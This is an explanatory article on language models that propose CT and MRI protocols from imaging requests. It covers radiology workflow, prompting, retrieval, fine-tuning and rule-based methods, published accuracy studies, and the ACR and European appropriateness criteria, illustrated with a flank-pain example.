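# Language models that propose imaging protocols: appropriateness, radiation dose and protocol errors

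## How an imaging protocol is chosen

Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) both produce cross-sectional pictures of the inside of the body, CT with X-rays and MRI with a strong magnet and radio waves. Before each examination, someone has to decide which part of the body to scan, how many times to scan it, whether to inject a substance that makes vessels and tissue stand out, and how to set the scanner. Hospitals group these choices into named sets called protocols. Matching a patient to a protocol is called "protocoling" or, more plainly, protocol assignment. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now propose the match from the text of a doctor's request.

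### From request to scan

The referring clinician, such as an emergency doctor, surgeon or general practitioner, sees the patient and writes the request, an order for a scan with a short reason in free text. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in imaging, interprets the images and often chooses the protocol. The technologist (called a radiographer in Britain) positions the patient and runs the scanner. A medical physicist seldom meets the patient but works on image quality and radiation dose for everyone the department scans.

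*The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2025) describes how British departments handle imaging requests. A request usually arrives on an electronic form, sometimes after decision-support software has suggested a type of scan to the referrer. Staff then vet it, checking that the referrer is entitled to ask, that the form is complete, and that the scan could reasonably answer the question. They usually choose the protocol in the same step. The booking team then finds a slot, the technologist scans the patient, and the radiologist writes the report. The booking team and technologists use the protocol to work out when the scan can happen and who can perform it.

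Different staff vet requests in different places. In Britain, radiographers usually handle CT and MRI requests and pass the complex ones to radiologists, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Vetting (triaging) and cancellation of inappropriate radiology requests* (2021). In the Ottawa emergency department studied in *Impact of clinical history on choice of abdominal/pelvic CT protocol* (Dang, Stefanski and colleagues, 2018), the radiologist who would read the scan chose the protocol. This was either a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) or an attending (a fully qualified one). MRI has extra handovers. *Automated Protocoling for MRI Exams* (Denck, Haas and colleagues, 2022) notes that a scheduler may first have to choose between a weaker and a stronger magnet, and that the technologist must then find the radiologist's choice in the scanner's own menu.

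### Three decisions that run together

Vetting involves several judgements. The College notes that departments use the word to mean booking the scan, setting its protocol, justifying it or authorising it.

Choosing an imaging protocol involves two decisions. The first is whether to scan at all and, if so, with which technique, such as CT, MRI or ultrasound. This is a question of appropriateness, meaning whether the expected benefit of that type of scan exceeds its expected harm. The referrer decides first, and the vetter confirms or changes the decision. The second decision is which named protocol to use within that technique. Teaching slides from the University of Wisconsin (2025) compare the clinician's order to choosing between a hamburger, a pizza and tacos, and the details that follow to picking the pizza place. A program that chooses well among CT protocols does not change the choice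 of technique, so a patient who needed an ultrasound would still get the wrong scan.

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2013) defines a CT protocol as all the settings and parameters that describe an examination. These include the X-ray tube's voltage, current and rotation speed, the thickness of the reconstructed slices, the amount of contrast agent and the breathing instructions. The department sets them in advance, and the scanner loads them when the technologist selects the protocol by name. Automatic controls or the technologist then adjust the exposure to the patient's size.

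AAPM asks for a team to manage CT protocols, made up of at least a lead CT radiologist, a lead technologist and a qualified medical physicist. The team should review every protocol at least every two years, and must review at least six common or high-dose ones every year, including the adult head and adult abdomen. It should also record each change and the reason for it, archive old versions and decide who may change settings on the scanner.

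Maintaining protocols takes considerable time. At the University of Wisconsin, each diagnostic CT scanner carries roughly 300 protocols, and the lead CT radiologist spends a fifth of a full-time post maintaining them, according to *Compliance with AAPM Practice Guideline 1.a*. Respondents to the *Survey of radiological optimization processes in Swedish hospitals* described tuning protocols on one reference scanner and copying them to others of the same model, and many named staff shortages as the obstacle to this work. Protocol lists also grow if nobody removes entries. Glazer and colleagues cut the number of CT and MRI protocols in their Boston health network by almost a third, according to AuntMinnie's *Variation in CT, MRI protocols can be reduced* (2018).

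### Phases, sequences and contrast

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and computes cross-sectional images from the X-rays that pass through. Dense things such as bone and most kidney stones look bright. Blood, muscle and organs look much alike, so the technologist often injects a contrast agent containing iodine, which absorbs X-rays, into a vein in the arm. What the images show then depends on how long after the injection they are taken. After roughly half a minute, the agent fills the arteries. After a little over a minute, in what radiologists call the portal venous phase, it has reached the veins and soaked into the organs. Several minutes later, the kidneys have filtered it into the urine, and the ureters, the tubes from kidney to bladder, look bright. Each scan at one of these times is called a phase, and each additional phase adds radiation dose.

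MRI uses no X-rays. An MRI protocol is a list of sequences for the technologist to run, each a pattern of radio pulses and magnetic field changes that brings out something different. One sequence makes fluid bright, another makes fat bright, and another shows where water moves less freely than it should, as in a fresh stroke. MRI contrast agents contain gadolinium, which changes the magnetic behaviour of nearby water so that tissue taking up the agent looks brighter on certain sequences. Extra sequences lengthen the scan but add no radiation dose.

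Adding contrast does not always make a scan more useful. Dang and colleagues give the example of contrast that the patient drinks, which fills the bowel with bright fluid and can make it very hard to see whether the bowel wall has lost its blood supply.

### One request, three candidate protocols

Suppose an emergency department sends a request that reads "left flank pain, rule out stone". The patient's record also shows a fever, reduced kidney function and an earlier allergic-type reaction to iodinated contrast, none of which appears in the request. At least three CT protocols are possible.

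A low-dose stone scan is a single pass from the kidneys to the bladder without injected contrast. Stones are dense enough to stand out in a grainy image, so the department can lower the radiation dose. The scan also shows swelling of a kidney caused by a blockage. It cannot show a renal infarct, an area of kidney whose blood supply has failed, which Dang and colleagues call impossible to diagnose without intravenous contrast. Infection within the kidney is also easy to miss.

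A single-phase scan of the abdomen and pelvis, with contrast in the portal venous phase, is the general-purpose choice. The four Ottawa readers picked a single-phase contrast scan for 55% to 63% of emergency requests. It shows an infected kidney, an abscess and many other possible causes of pain on that side. However, contrast in the kidneys can hide small stones, which are what the clinician asked about.

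The multi-phase urinary tract scan, or CT urogram, typically combines a pass without contrast, a pass while the kidney tissue is bright and a late pass when contrast fills the ureters. It can show stones, masses, infection and growths in the lining of the urinary tract. It exposes the patient to several times the radiation of a single pass and requires a wait on the table. The late pass may also be less useful in this patient, because poorly working kidneys excrete the contrast slowly.

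The wording of the request suggests a stone scan. The fever raises the possibility of an infected kidney behind a blocked ureter, which is an emergency and a reason to use contrast. The patient's reduced kidney function and earlier reaction to contrast are reasons to avoid it. A reader who sees only the request will choose the stone scan without knowing that there were reasons for and against contrast.

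*Natural Language Processing for Imaging Protocol Assignment* (Xavier and Chen, 2022) lists 33 abdominal CT protocols used at the Cleveland Clinic and sorts them into 11 groups. Among 94,501 scans, the renal stone protocol accounted for about 4%, urograms for 6%, and the group of general abdomen-and-pelvis scans, with and without contrast, for 70%. One of the clinic's urograms is a "split bolus" version, in which the technologist injects the contrast in portions so that one pass can replace two.

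### Why the choice is hard

Imaging requests are short and often incomplete. In Xavier and Chen's data, the median request was 12 words long, including the text of the diagnosis code. Denck and colleagues cite a comparison of 315 CT and MRI requests with the clinicians' notes, in which 81% of the stated reasons were incomplete and 42% were inconsistent with the notes. The missing information could have affected the protocol in 8% of cases and the reading of the images in 43%. *Incomplete Radiology Requests Are the Norm*, an audit at a Moroccan hospital, found that a third of requests did not include a diagnostic purpose.

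The same request can call for different scans depending on what the clinician suspects. Raju, Woodburn and colleagues (2022) give the example of "abdominal pain" in *A Review of Published Machine Learning Natural Language Processing Applications*. A suspected stone calls for a scan without contrast, suspected appendicitis for a portal venous scan, and a suspected blocked artery to the bowel for several phases. In a study by Dang and colleagues, four radiologists graded the histories in 350 consecutive emergency requests from 1 to 5 and stated how many protocols could reasonably answer each request. For three of the four, better histories were associated with fewer candidate protocols, more strongly among the attendings than the residents. The fourth radiologist's ratings showed no such pattern.

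The rest of the patient's record would help the vetter, and the College wants blood results and clinic letters to be one click away. In Ottawa, time pressure meant that the kidney blood test was generally the only laboratory result readily available. Denck and colleagues found a similar gap in the information for MRI of the neck. Half of the diagnoses that led to the ordinary protocol also led to the one for patients with metal in the spine, and it was impossible to tell from the diagnosis whether a patient had any metal there.

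Protocol names also vary between scanners, even within one practice. Denck and colleagues compared three MRI scanners of the same model, running the same software, in one private practice. Each held about 100 protocols. Two scanners at the same site shared 83% of their protocol names, as a proportion of the shorter list, and the overlap fell to 79% for a scanner at the practice's other site. A name that identifies a specific protocol at one site may therefore not exist on a scanner at another.

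### Time, interruptions and disagreement

Assigning a protocol takes well under a minute on average. Wasser, Galante and colleagues timed 13 radiologists for *Optimizing Radiologist e-Prescribing of CT Oral Contrast Agent Using a Protocoling Portal* (2013) and found an average of 40 seconds a case. Jafari and colleagues timed the vetting of 344 requests at a British hospital in 2025, and Radiology Business reported the results in *Vetting imaging orders for appropriateness represents a 'substantial hidden workload'*. The average was 31 seconds overall, 42 for CT and 61 when a resident did the vetting. The team also estimated that vetting takes over 344 staff hours a month across the hospital. That total looks too high, because at 31 seconds each it would require about 40,000 requests a month, and the article gives the volume as tens of thousands a year.

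Radiology Business reported that observers in one academic neuroradiology reading room saw trainees spend about 37% of their time on tasks other than reading images. Denck and colleagues put protocol assignment at 17% of such time. Together, these figures come to roughly 6% of the working day. Raju and colleagues give an upper figure of 6.3%, which is close enough that both may come from the same observation.

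The interruptions probably matter more than the time spent assigning each protocol. At the University of Iowa, residents on weeknight shifts were interrupted about 46 times each, including about 24 requests to assign a protocol, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology residents face an average of 46 interruptions during 1 night shift*. In the neuroradiology reading room studied in *Quantifying disruption of workflow by phone calls* (2019), CT and MRI technologists made 48% of the calls. In the eye-tracking experiment *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, interrupted radiologists took longer to finish a case because they remembered poorly which areas they had already searched.

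Radiologists also disagree with one another, especially when the choice is detailed. For MRI, two experienced radiologists in *Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model* agreed almost perfectly when they only had to name the body region and say whether to give contrast. Choosing individual sequences is harder. In *Automated MRI protocoling in neuroradiology in the era of large language models*, four radiologists averaged 81% accuracy against a neuroradiologist's reference.

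CT protocols are also assigned inconsistently. *Automated Chest CT Protocol Selection via Large Language Model Derived Text Embeddings* (Hosseini, Pouromidi and colleagues, 2026) compared the protocols that staff had originally assigned to 300 past chest CT requests at a Toronto hospital with the consensus of four radiologists. The two matched in 83% of cases, but in only 63% of those where the consensus was the standard chest scan with contrast. For two protocols, one for lung cancer and one for masses in the middle of the chest, all four radiologists rejected every original assignment. The researchers deliberately included rare protocols, so 83% is not the rate for routine work.

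Some of this disagreement is harmless. Yee's *GPT-4o bests radiologists for protocoling abdominal and pelvic CT scans* describes a study in which Buckley and colleagues compared the original human choice with a reference protocol for 548 patients who had abdominal or pelvic CT. The two matched in 76% of cases, or 88% counting alternatives that the judges thought equally good. Other differences look more like temperament. Given identical requests, one Ottawa attending would have sent 19% of patients to ultrasound, MRI or another non-CT test, and the other 3%. The attending who sent fewer patients to other tests chose multi-phase CT nearly three times as often. The four Ottawa readers' agreement on how many protocols would be acceptable was 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

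### Why the task suits a language model

Much of the work is routine. Tudor and colleagues reviewed more than 273,000 CT and MRI orders and found that radiologists changed the ordered examination in 4% of cases and technologists in 1%, according to Radiology Business' *Order entry workflow could be a prime target for automation*. Most of the changes involved poor kidney function or a contrast allergy, both of which the flank-pain patient has, or an order too general for the organ in question.

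A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it follow written instructions and sort text into categories. It is well suited to protocol assignment, which takes a few words of free text and returns one label from a fixed local list. Hospitals also hold years of past requests paired with the protocols that staff assigned; Hosseini and colleagues had 285,123 for chest CT alone. Raju and colleagues warn that such records reflect the habits and disagreements of the people who made them, because a trainee and an experienced radiologist may have assigned different protocols to the same request. Some protocols are also rare in the records; only 139 of Xavier and Chen's 94,501 abdominal scans were cystograms, which examine the bladder.

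## How a language model turns a request into a protocol

A program that assigns protocols has to turn a few words of free text into one entry on the department's protocol list. There are five common ways to do this with a language model. Staff can write the department's rules into the model's instructions, or let the program look up the relevant rules or similar past cases. They can train the model further on past assignments, or train a small classifier on the numbers the model computes from the text. They can use the model only to extract facts from the text, and let fixed rules choose the protocol.

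### Keyword rules, classical machine learning and BERT

The simplest automatic method searches the request for particular words. If "stone" appears, the program proposes the stone scan. That works for "left flank pain, rule out stone", but it would also propose that scan for a patient with a suspected abscess after a stone operation. Somebody also has to write a rule for every abbreviation, misspelling and exception.

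Classical machine learning replaced hand-written rules with statistics. The program turns each request into a row of numbers. In the simplest version, each word in the vocabulary gets a 1 if it appears in the request and a 0 if it doesn't. A learning algorithm then finds which words went with which protocol in past requests. Raju and colleagues found only five such studies when they searched in early 2021. All five discarded very common words and reduced the rest to their dictionary form, so that "scanned" and "scanning" counted as one word.

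This kind of tidying can remove meaning. Chillakuru, Munjal and colleagues (2021), in *Development and web deployment of an automated neuroradiology MRI protocoling tool*, replaced "no", "rule out", "r/o" and "absent" with a single negation tag and attached it to every later word in the sentence. This makes "rule out stone" and "no stone" identical, though only the first is a reason to look for a stone. Their program for spine MRI decided whether to give contrast and was right 83% of the time. It sensibly associated "mass" and "infection" with contrast, and "disc" and "fall" with no contrast. It also associated "angiosarcoma", a cancer, with no contrast, probably because of a chance pattern in the data. Several of its errors involved patients with ordinary back trouble and a history of cancer, such as a man with sciatica and past prostate cancer for whom it left out contrast.

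BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents each word with numbers that depend on the words around it, so "stone" gets different numbers after "rule out" than after "no". Developers adapt BERT, which does not write answers, by adding a final layer that scores every protocol and then training the whole network on past requests. In *Evaluation of a BERT Natural Language Processing Model*, Yao, Alabousi and Mironov applied this method to 222,392 CT and MRI examinations from one Canadian university hospital, with 300 possible protocols.

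Standard BERT can process only about 500 word pieces at a time. The Mayo Clinic therefore tried a variant called BigBird that can process 8,192, according to AuntMinnie's *Mayo trains modified BigBird model for autoprotocoling*. The team found one model per region easier to maintain than one per radiology division. Each separately trained model must be updated when protocols change.

### Writing the rules into the prompt

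Newer language models follow written instructions, so a department can use one without training a model. Staff write a prompt that contains the list of protocols, the rules for using each one and usually a few worked examples. A program then adds the patient's request to the end, and the model returns the name of a protocol.

For the flank-pain patient, the prompt might include a rule that a suspected kidney stone calls for a low-dose scan without contrast, and the model will almost certainly propose that scan. The same prompt may contain a rule about fever with a blocked kidney, but the request does not mention fever, so nothing in the text triggers that rule.

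Sacoransky, Azizi and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 300 consecutive abdominal CT requests, as HealthManagement describes in *Automating Abdominal CT Protocoling with LLMs*. The prompt contained the hospital's own guidelines and some examples, and two abdominal radiologists agreed on the reference standard, which used 20 protocols. The best of three OpenAI models, o1-mini, matched the reference protocol in 87.7% of cases, and the other two were within 1.5 percentage points on every task. Running all 300 requests cost between $0.27 and $1.21. The models tended to make mistakes on the less common, more complex protocols, and o3-mini often picked a specialised protocol where the radiologists wanted the routine scan.

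A language model's accuracy in choosing a protocol depends heavily on the written rules it is given. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, reported by AuntMinnie in 2024, GPT-4 chose among four protocols for 796 chest CT requests from a hospital in London, Ontario. Its accuracy was 79% without rules, 88% with them and 90% after the team refined them. The 79% is only slightly better than the 76% a program would have scored by always choosing the most common protocol, which was correct for 605 of the requests.

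The format of the answer can also affect accuracy. A hospital's booking system needs a fixed label, but a model may return a paragraph unless its output is restricted. Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro*, tested five models on 100 invented requests modelled on real ones, once with free answers and once with a strict list of options. They counted a case as correct only if the technique, body region, contrast phase and urgency were all right. The strict format lowered GPT-5-Thinking's score from 76% to 53% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 53% to 66%. The scores of three open models, which hospitals can run on their own computers, hardly changed. The scoring differed slightly between formats, because radiologists judged all the free answers by hand but reviewed the strict ones only where an automatic comparison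 found a mismatch. Still, a department that changes the output format or the model should probably test the whole set-up again.

When a protocol changes, staff edit the prompt, and the change applies from the next request. The Toronto radiologist Rajesh Bhayana uses a model in practice to preselect abdominal CT protocols, which a radiologist then confirms or adjusts. His team's prompt is seven pages long and covers more than 40 protocols, according to *A Closer Look at Automated LLM Protocoling for Abdominal and Pelvic CT* (Hall, 2026). Bhayana gives a decision to use less oral contrast as an example of an easy change.

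The models in Sacoransky's study gave the wrong advice on bowel contrast in 19 cases, probably because the prompt did not reflect that emergency departments had been using it less.

### Looking up rules or past cases

A prompt can become too long or too crowded if it includes all of a department's documents. Retrieval-augmented generation avoids this by searching a store of documents for the passages closest to the request and giving the model only those.

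*Automated MRI protocoling in neuroradiology in the era of large language models* describes how a language model chose MRI protocols at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The team split the department's document of 63 MRI protocols into pieces of up to 400 characters. A separate model turned each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new clinical question, the program computed a vector in the same way, found the four nearest protocols and put them in the prompt. The language model then picked one of the four and copied out its sequences.

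With retrieval, GPT-4o's accuracy in choosing sequences rose from 43% to 81%, and that of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 38% to 70%. Without retrieval, the models had to build a protocol from a list of all the department's sequence names, with no indication of which ones belonged together. The gain therefore measures the value of having the local protocols, and is weak evidence on whether searching for them is better than pasting in the whole document. If each protocol were stored as one piece of text, all 63 would total at most about 25,000 characters, roughly the length of the Toronto prompt. *Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model* reports that a team in Singapore put its entire MRI protocol table in the prompt and needed no search.

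The search step can cause errors because the model cannot choose the right protocol if it is not among the four results. This happened in 19 of the 100 Berlin cases with GPT-4o. In eight of them, a vague question needed a general protocol, but the search returned protocols for specific diseases. In four, the search found the right family of protocols but the wrong one within it, for example confusing tumour follow-up with suspected recurrence. Other failures included misread medical terms, confusion between brain and spine protocols, and one search that followed an old diagnosis instead of the current symptoms.

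A search for "left flank pain, rule out stone" would probably return the stone scan, the urogram and perhaps a kidney-mass protocol. A separate passage on patients with earlier contrast reactions would rank low, because it shares no words with the request and has a different meaning. If the store holds past cases instead, the search will find earlier patients with flank pain, most of whom had the stone scan.

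Staff can add or replace a document without retraining the model. If the search uses past cases, they also have to remove or relabel the old examples, or it will keep returning a protocol that the department has dropped. Other groups search national guidelines in the same way to judge whether a scan is appropriate.

### Fine-tuning on past assignments

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on the hospital's own pairs of requests and protocols until it reproduces the local choices without written rules. It requires thousands of past requests, a suitable computer and someone to check the protocol labels.

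The labels can also depend on information missing from the model's input. Staff who assigned protocols to past flank-pain requests may have checked kidney blood test results or allergies before choosing, but the training data often records the choice without the reason. The same few words then appear sometimes with a stone scan and sometimes with another protocol, with nothing to explain the difference, so the model will learn to choose the most common one.

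*Automated Prediction of Radiological Protocols Using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a Mayo Clinic study, is the largest comparison of fine-tuning with retrieval. It used 498,228 patient records from sites in Arizona, Florida and Minnesota, covering six radiology divisions. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for each site and tested it with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the model also searched an index of procedure and diagnosis text limited to the relevant division.

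Both versions had F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.90. For each protocol, F1 is the harmonic mean of the proportion of the model's proposals of that protocol that were right and the proportion of requests needing the protocol that received it. The harmonic mean is low if either proportion is low. A protocol with proportions of 0.9 and 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72, below their simple average of 0.75.

Overall, retrieval matched fine-tuning alone or did slightly worse, but it did consistently better in some divisions, such as musculoskeletal imaging. The retrieval version also sometimes answered "Not Enough Information", mostly in divisions where the wording of requests varied widely. That answer could be useful for a request that mentions only flank pain, since a person would then have to look at the record. The team argues for retrieval mainly because updating an index takes far less work than retraining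 a model. The team has not yet tested either version on live requests.

Kanemaru, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment*, show that fine-tuning can require little data and computing power. At a Tokyo hospital, they took a BERT model pre-trained on Japanese Wikipedia, which they call a large language model, and trained it on 2,829 requests from 2021, using a workstation with an ordinary graphics card. The model chose among 12 CT protocols based on the patient's age, the body region and the stated reason for the scan. They tested it on 800 requests from 2023, because many of the hospital's doctors change every year and the wording of requests changes with them. The model's first choice was right for 92.3% of the test requests, and one of its first two choices was right for 96.3%.

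Those 12 protocols do not include the stone scan. At that hospital, the referring doctor decides whether to use contrast, so the team trained only on requests for scans with contrast. The Tokyo model could therefore answer "left flank pain, rule out stone" only with a contrast protocol, such as a routine scan or a three-phase urinary tract scan. The team also left out any protocol that made up less than 0.3% of requests. A fine-tuned classifier can't answer "none of these" unless its developers add that option.

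Kanemaru and colleagues also had two radiology residents and two more experienced radiologists each assign protocols to 400 requests twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the model's top two choices on the screen and once without. The suggestions cut the residents' time by 14% and the radiologists' by 12%. The residents' accuracy rose from 91% to 94%, while the radiologists' stayed at about 92%.

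Some of the model's suggestions were misleading. One patient had fever, joint pain and a raised D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting. A resident working alone correctly chose the routine scan, but chose a scan for clots in the lungs when shown the model's suggestion. Another patient was vomiting blood and had a long-standing clotting disease of the lungs. The model again proposed the scan for lung clots, but both readers chose a general scan of the arteries instead.

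Changing a protocol is harder with a fine-tuned model than with a prompted one. If a department renames a protocol, a small program can translate the old name into the new one. If it splits one protocol into two, staff have to relabel past requests or wait for enough new ones to accumulate, then train and test the model again. Large commercial models allow fine-tuning too. *Could LLMs Enhance Protocoling Efficiency for Abdominal and Pelvic CTs?* (Hall, 2026) reports that the Toronto abdominal CT team tried both fine-tuning and prompting on GPT-4o.

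### Training a classifier on the model's numbers

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Developers can average these lists into one per request and train a much simpler program to predict the protocol from it. Hosseini and colleagues built their Toronto chest CT classifier this way.

The simple program is often logistic regression. For each protocol k, it learns a list of weights w(k) and a constant b(k), and computes a score s(k) = w(k)·e + b(k), where e is the request's vector. It then converts the scores to probabilities with P(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)), where the sum is over all protocols j. Suppose there are three protocols, and the flank-pain request scores 3 for the stone scan, 1 for the general contrast scan and 0 for the urogram. The probabilities are then about 84%, 11% and 4%.

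The department can use these numbers to decide which requests a person must check. Chillakuru and colleagues found that their older programs gave most correct answers with high confidence, while wrong answers were spread more evenly across confidence levels. But the 84% means only that similar wording usually led to a stone scan in the past, and the patient's fever does not affect it.

When a protocol changes, developers can quickly retrain the classifier without changing the large model. They still need examples of the new protocol, and rare protocols may never have enough. Hosseini and colleagues excluded protocols with fewer than 100 past examples.

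### Extracting facts and letting rules decide

Developers can use the language model only to answer a fixed set of questions about the text, such as whether the doctor suspects a stone, whether the patient has a fever and whether the patient has reacted to contrast before. An ordinary program then chooses the protocol by applying the department's rules to the answers. The Singapore team used this arrangement to decide on body region and contrast for MRI.

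For the flank-pain request, the extracted facts would be a suspected stone, left-sided pain, and "not stated" for everything else. If the rules treat "not stated" as "no", the program proposes the stone scan. If they treat the two differently, it can prompt someone to check kidney function and allergies first.

With the full record, the model could extract all four relevant facts, and the rules for and against contrast would then conflict. A person can see which rules applied and why, which is much harder with a fine-tuned model. But somebody has to write a rule for the combination in advance. If nobody wrote one for an infected, possibly blocked kidney in a patient who has reacted to contrast, the program either stops or follows whichever rule comes first.

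This brings back the old keyword system's rules but replaces its word search with a language model. The model can recognise a fever in "temp 38.9 overnight", which a search for "fever" would miss. Staff can change a protocol by changing only the rules, unless a new rule depends on a fact the model doesn't already extract. They can also run the new rules on facts extracted from past requests to see which patients would have had a different scan.

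### Why accuracy figures are hard to compare

Chillakuru's spine program was right 83% of the time, Sacoransky's best prompted model 87.7% and the Tokyo BERT model 92.3%. These figures are not enough to conclude that fine-tuning a BERT model is the best method.

But the programs in such studies did different tasks, as the earlier MRI studies reviewed by Denck and colleagues show, some of which also covered CT.

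| Protocols to choose from | Information given to the program | Test requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 brain MRI | Reason for scan | 2,797 | 82.9% |
| 14 abdominal and pelvic MRI | Reason for scan | 82 | 93% |
| 17 musculoskeletal MRI | Department, region, contrast, age, sex | 1,018 | 94.2% |
| 88 CT | Procedure, department, anatomy, patient history | 41,634 | 92.2% |
| 293 MRI | Procedure, department, anatomy, patient history | 98,193 | 86.9% |
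| 400 CT and MRI | Reason, comments, requested procedure | 29,300 | 72% |

Choosing among 400 protocols is usually harder than choosing among 14, but the length of the list does not fully explain why some programs do better than others. The program with 88 CT protocols did better than the one with 13 brain protocols, and it had more information. The musculoskeletal program received the contrast decision as an input, so someone had already made part of the choice.

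Accuracy can also vary with the list of protocols used, even when the data are the same. In *Deep-learning based Tools for Automated Protocol Definition of Advanced Diagnostic Imaging Exams*, Nencka, Sherafati and colleagues (2021) trained separate models on over 116,000 MRI examinations using lists of 200, 93 and 48 protocols. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% across the three lists.

Studies also differ in which protocol they count as correct. Some compare the program's choice with that of an expert panel, and others with whatever staff chose at the time. Chillakuru and colleagues reviewed 31 spine cases in which their program disagreed with the original choice with at least 90% confidence. They judged that the program was wrong in two cases, that three were ambiguous, and that in the rest the program's choice suited the request better than the original.

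Comparisons on a single data set are more informative. Kanemaru and colleagues cite a neuroradiology study in which a fine-tuned BERT model was 93% accurate, compared with 97% for human readers, and did better than four older methods. Even at equal accuracy, prompting would have an advantage over fine-tuning for a department without thousands of reliable past assignments, because it doesn't need them for training.

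### The request alone, or the record too

Several of these programs had only the request to work from. Sacoransky's models had no access to the medical record, and the Tokyo model had no laboratory results or earlier scans. Denck and colleagues describe a program that decided whether musculoskeletal MRI needed contrast. Its decisions agreed with the reference in 83.2% of cases, and with those of a second reader who had only the stated reason for the scan in 88.6%. Some of its apparent errors therefore occurred because the request did not contain the information needed to decide.

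One remedy is to have a language model write a better request. In *Radiologically Relevant Clinical History Summarization with Large Language Models* (August 2026), Serapio, Chen and colleagues tested this at the University of California, San Francisco, using the de-identified records of 28,313 patients. According to AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?*, each model wrote a new reason for the scan from the referring clinician's original reason and the patient's 10 most recent clinical notes. The team chose the best commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best open one, Qwen 2.5-7B, for a study with 20 radiologists.

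The radiologists compared four versions for each of 241 examinations: the referring clinician's, a radiologist's, and one from each model. They rated each version on a five-point scale for how comprehensive and factual it was, and ranked the four by usefulness.

| Rating or ranking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen 2.5-7B | Referring clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top mark for comprehensiveness | 37% | 28% | 7% |
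| Top mark for factuality | 68% | 60% | 50% |

Claude's version ranked first for choosing a protocol in 41% of evaluations and for interpreting the images in 45%. Random ranking would put each of the four versions first about 25% of the time.

The radiologists in this study did not choose protocols, so it measured which histories they preferred to work from, not whether patients would have had better scans. Comprehensiveness influenced the overall rankings most, but a fuller history is not always more accurate. Claude's histories scored below the top mark for factuality in about a third of evaluations. An editorial by Yilmaz and Cardoza-Ochoa, which AuntMinnie quotes, leaves open whether the new histories improve protocol selection.

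Extra history can also lead a model to the wrong choice. The Tokyo model chose the lung scan for the patient who was vomiting blood, probably because the request mentioned an old lung disease, and one of the Berlin searches was based on a past diagnosis. These are single cases, but the risk is likely to grow as the text gets longer.

For the flank-pain patient, the 10 latest notes would very likely mention the fever, since the emergency team would have recorded it that day, and might mention the kidney function. The reaction to contrast could be years old and recorded only in the allergy list, which is not a clinical note. A program given only the notes could then write a fuller request that includes a good reason to use contrast but omits the reaction.

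## Whether the scan should be done at all

The programs described so far start from a scan that a clinician has already ordered. Other programs address the earlier question of whether to scan and which technique to use. Researchers score them mainly by how often they agree with published guidelines, so the scores depend on how experts write those guidelines.

### What "appropriate" means

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body for US radiologists, takes its definition of appropriateness from the RAND/UCLA method, which pools expert judgement. For a procedure to be appropriate, its expected benefit must exceed its expected harm "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing", leaving cost aside (*ACR Appropriateness Criteria Rating Round Information*, 2021). Benefits include longer life and relief of pain or anxiety, while harms include illness, pain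 and time lost from work.

The definition concerns expected benefit rather than the scan's result, so a scan that finds nothing may still have been appropriate when the doctor ordered it.

Choosing the right protocol is a separate question from whether the scan should be done. Suppose a pregnant woman has sudden flank pain and her doctor orders a CT scan. A program that picks the low-dose stone protocol has made no protocol error. But for suspected stones in pregnancy, the American College of Radiology's *Acute Onset Flank Pain-Suspicion of Stone Disease (Urolithiasis)* puts ultrasound in its top appropriateness category and CT without contrast in the middle one. If ultrasound would have answered the question, the CT exposed her and the fetus to radiation unnecessarily. A good protocol reduces the harm of a needless scan, but the patient still receives radiation, which slightly raises cancer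 risk, and may have follow-up tests for harmless findings.

### How the American criteria are built

In late 1993, the American College of Radiology set up a task force to write its Appropriateness Criteria, after one of its leaders told a committee of the US House of Representatives that radiologists were ready to write guidelines against inappropriate imaging, according to the College's *About the ACR AC*. Applied Radiology's *ACR Releases Updated Appropriateness Criteria* reports that the criteria now cover 221 topics, such as suspected kidney stones. The College divides the topics into more than 1,050 variants, each describing a kind of patient and a stage of the work-up, such as a first scan or a follow-up.

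For each variant, a panel of experts rates a list of possible procedures from 1 to 9. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean "usually appropriate", 4 to 6 "may be appropriate" and 1 to 3 "usually not appropriate". Members read a summary of the evidence and vote anonymously, and the median becomes the rating. If the votes are too spread out, the panel holds a conference call and votes again. If they are still too spread out, the procedure gets a 5 and the label "may be appropriate (disagreement)". A 5 can therefore mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the experts could not agree.

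The appendix to the American College of Radiology's *Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* shows how 18 panel members voted on chest CT without contrast for patients who have a negative D-dimer blood test and are not very likely to have a clot in the lungs. Eight members gave the scan a 1 and four gave it a 2, but one gave it a 9. The median was 2, so the scan is rated "usually not appropriate". The College graded the evidence for this rating as limited. A doctor who looks up only the category won't see the spread of votes or the evidence grade.

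Each procedure also has a relative radiation level, shown as a row of radiation symbols. Three symbols mean 1 to 10 millisieverts for an adult. In the stone topic, a plain X-ray of the abdomen and a single-pass CT both have three symbols, while the CT urogram has four. The symbols discourage multi-phase scans, but they are too coarse for comparing single-pass protocols.

### The European iGuide

The European Society of Radiology adapted the American criteria, with the College's help, into a program called the iGuide. A doctor enters the reason for the scan and receives a score from 1 to 9 for each suitable examination. The iGuide contains more than 4,000 clinical scenarios, about 2,300 of them with scores, according to *CT and MRI imaging in Sweden*. Its scores and evidence are largely the same as in the American criteria. The main difference is that a doctor queries the iGuide instead of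 reading through tables.

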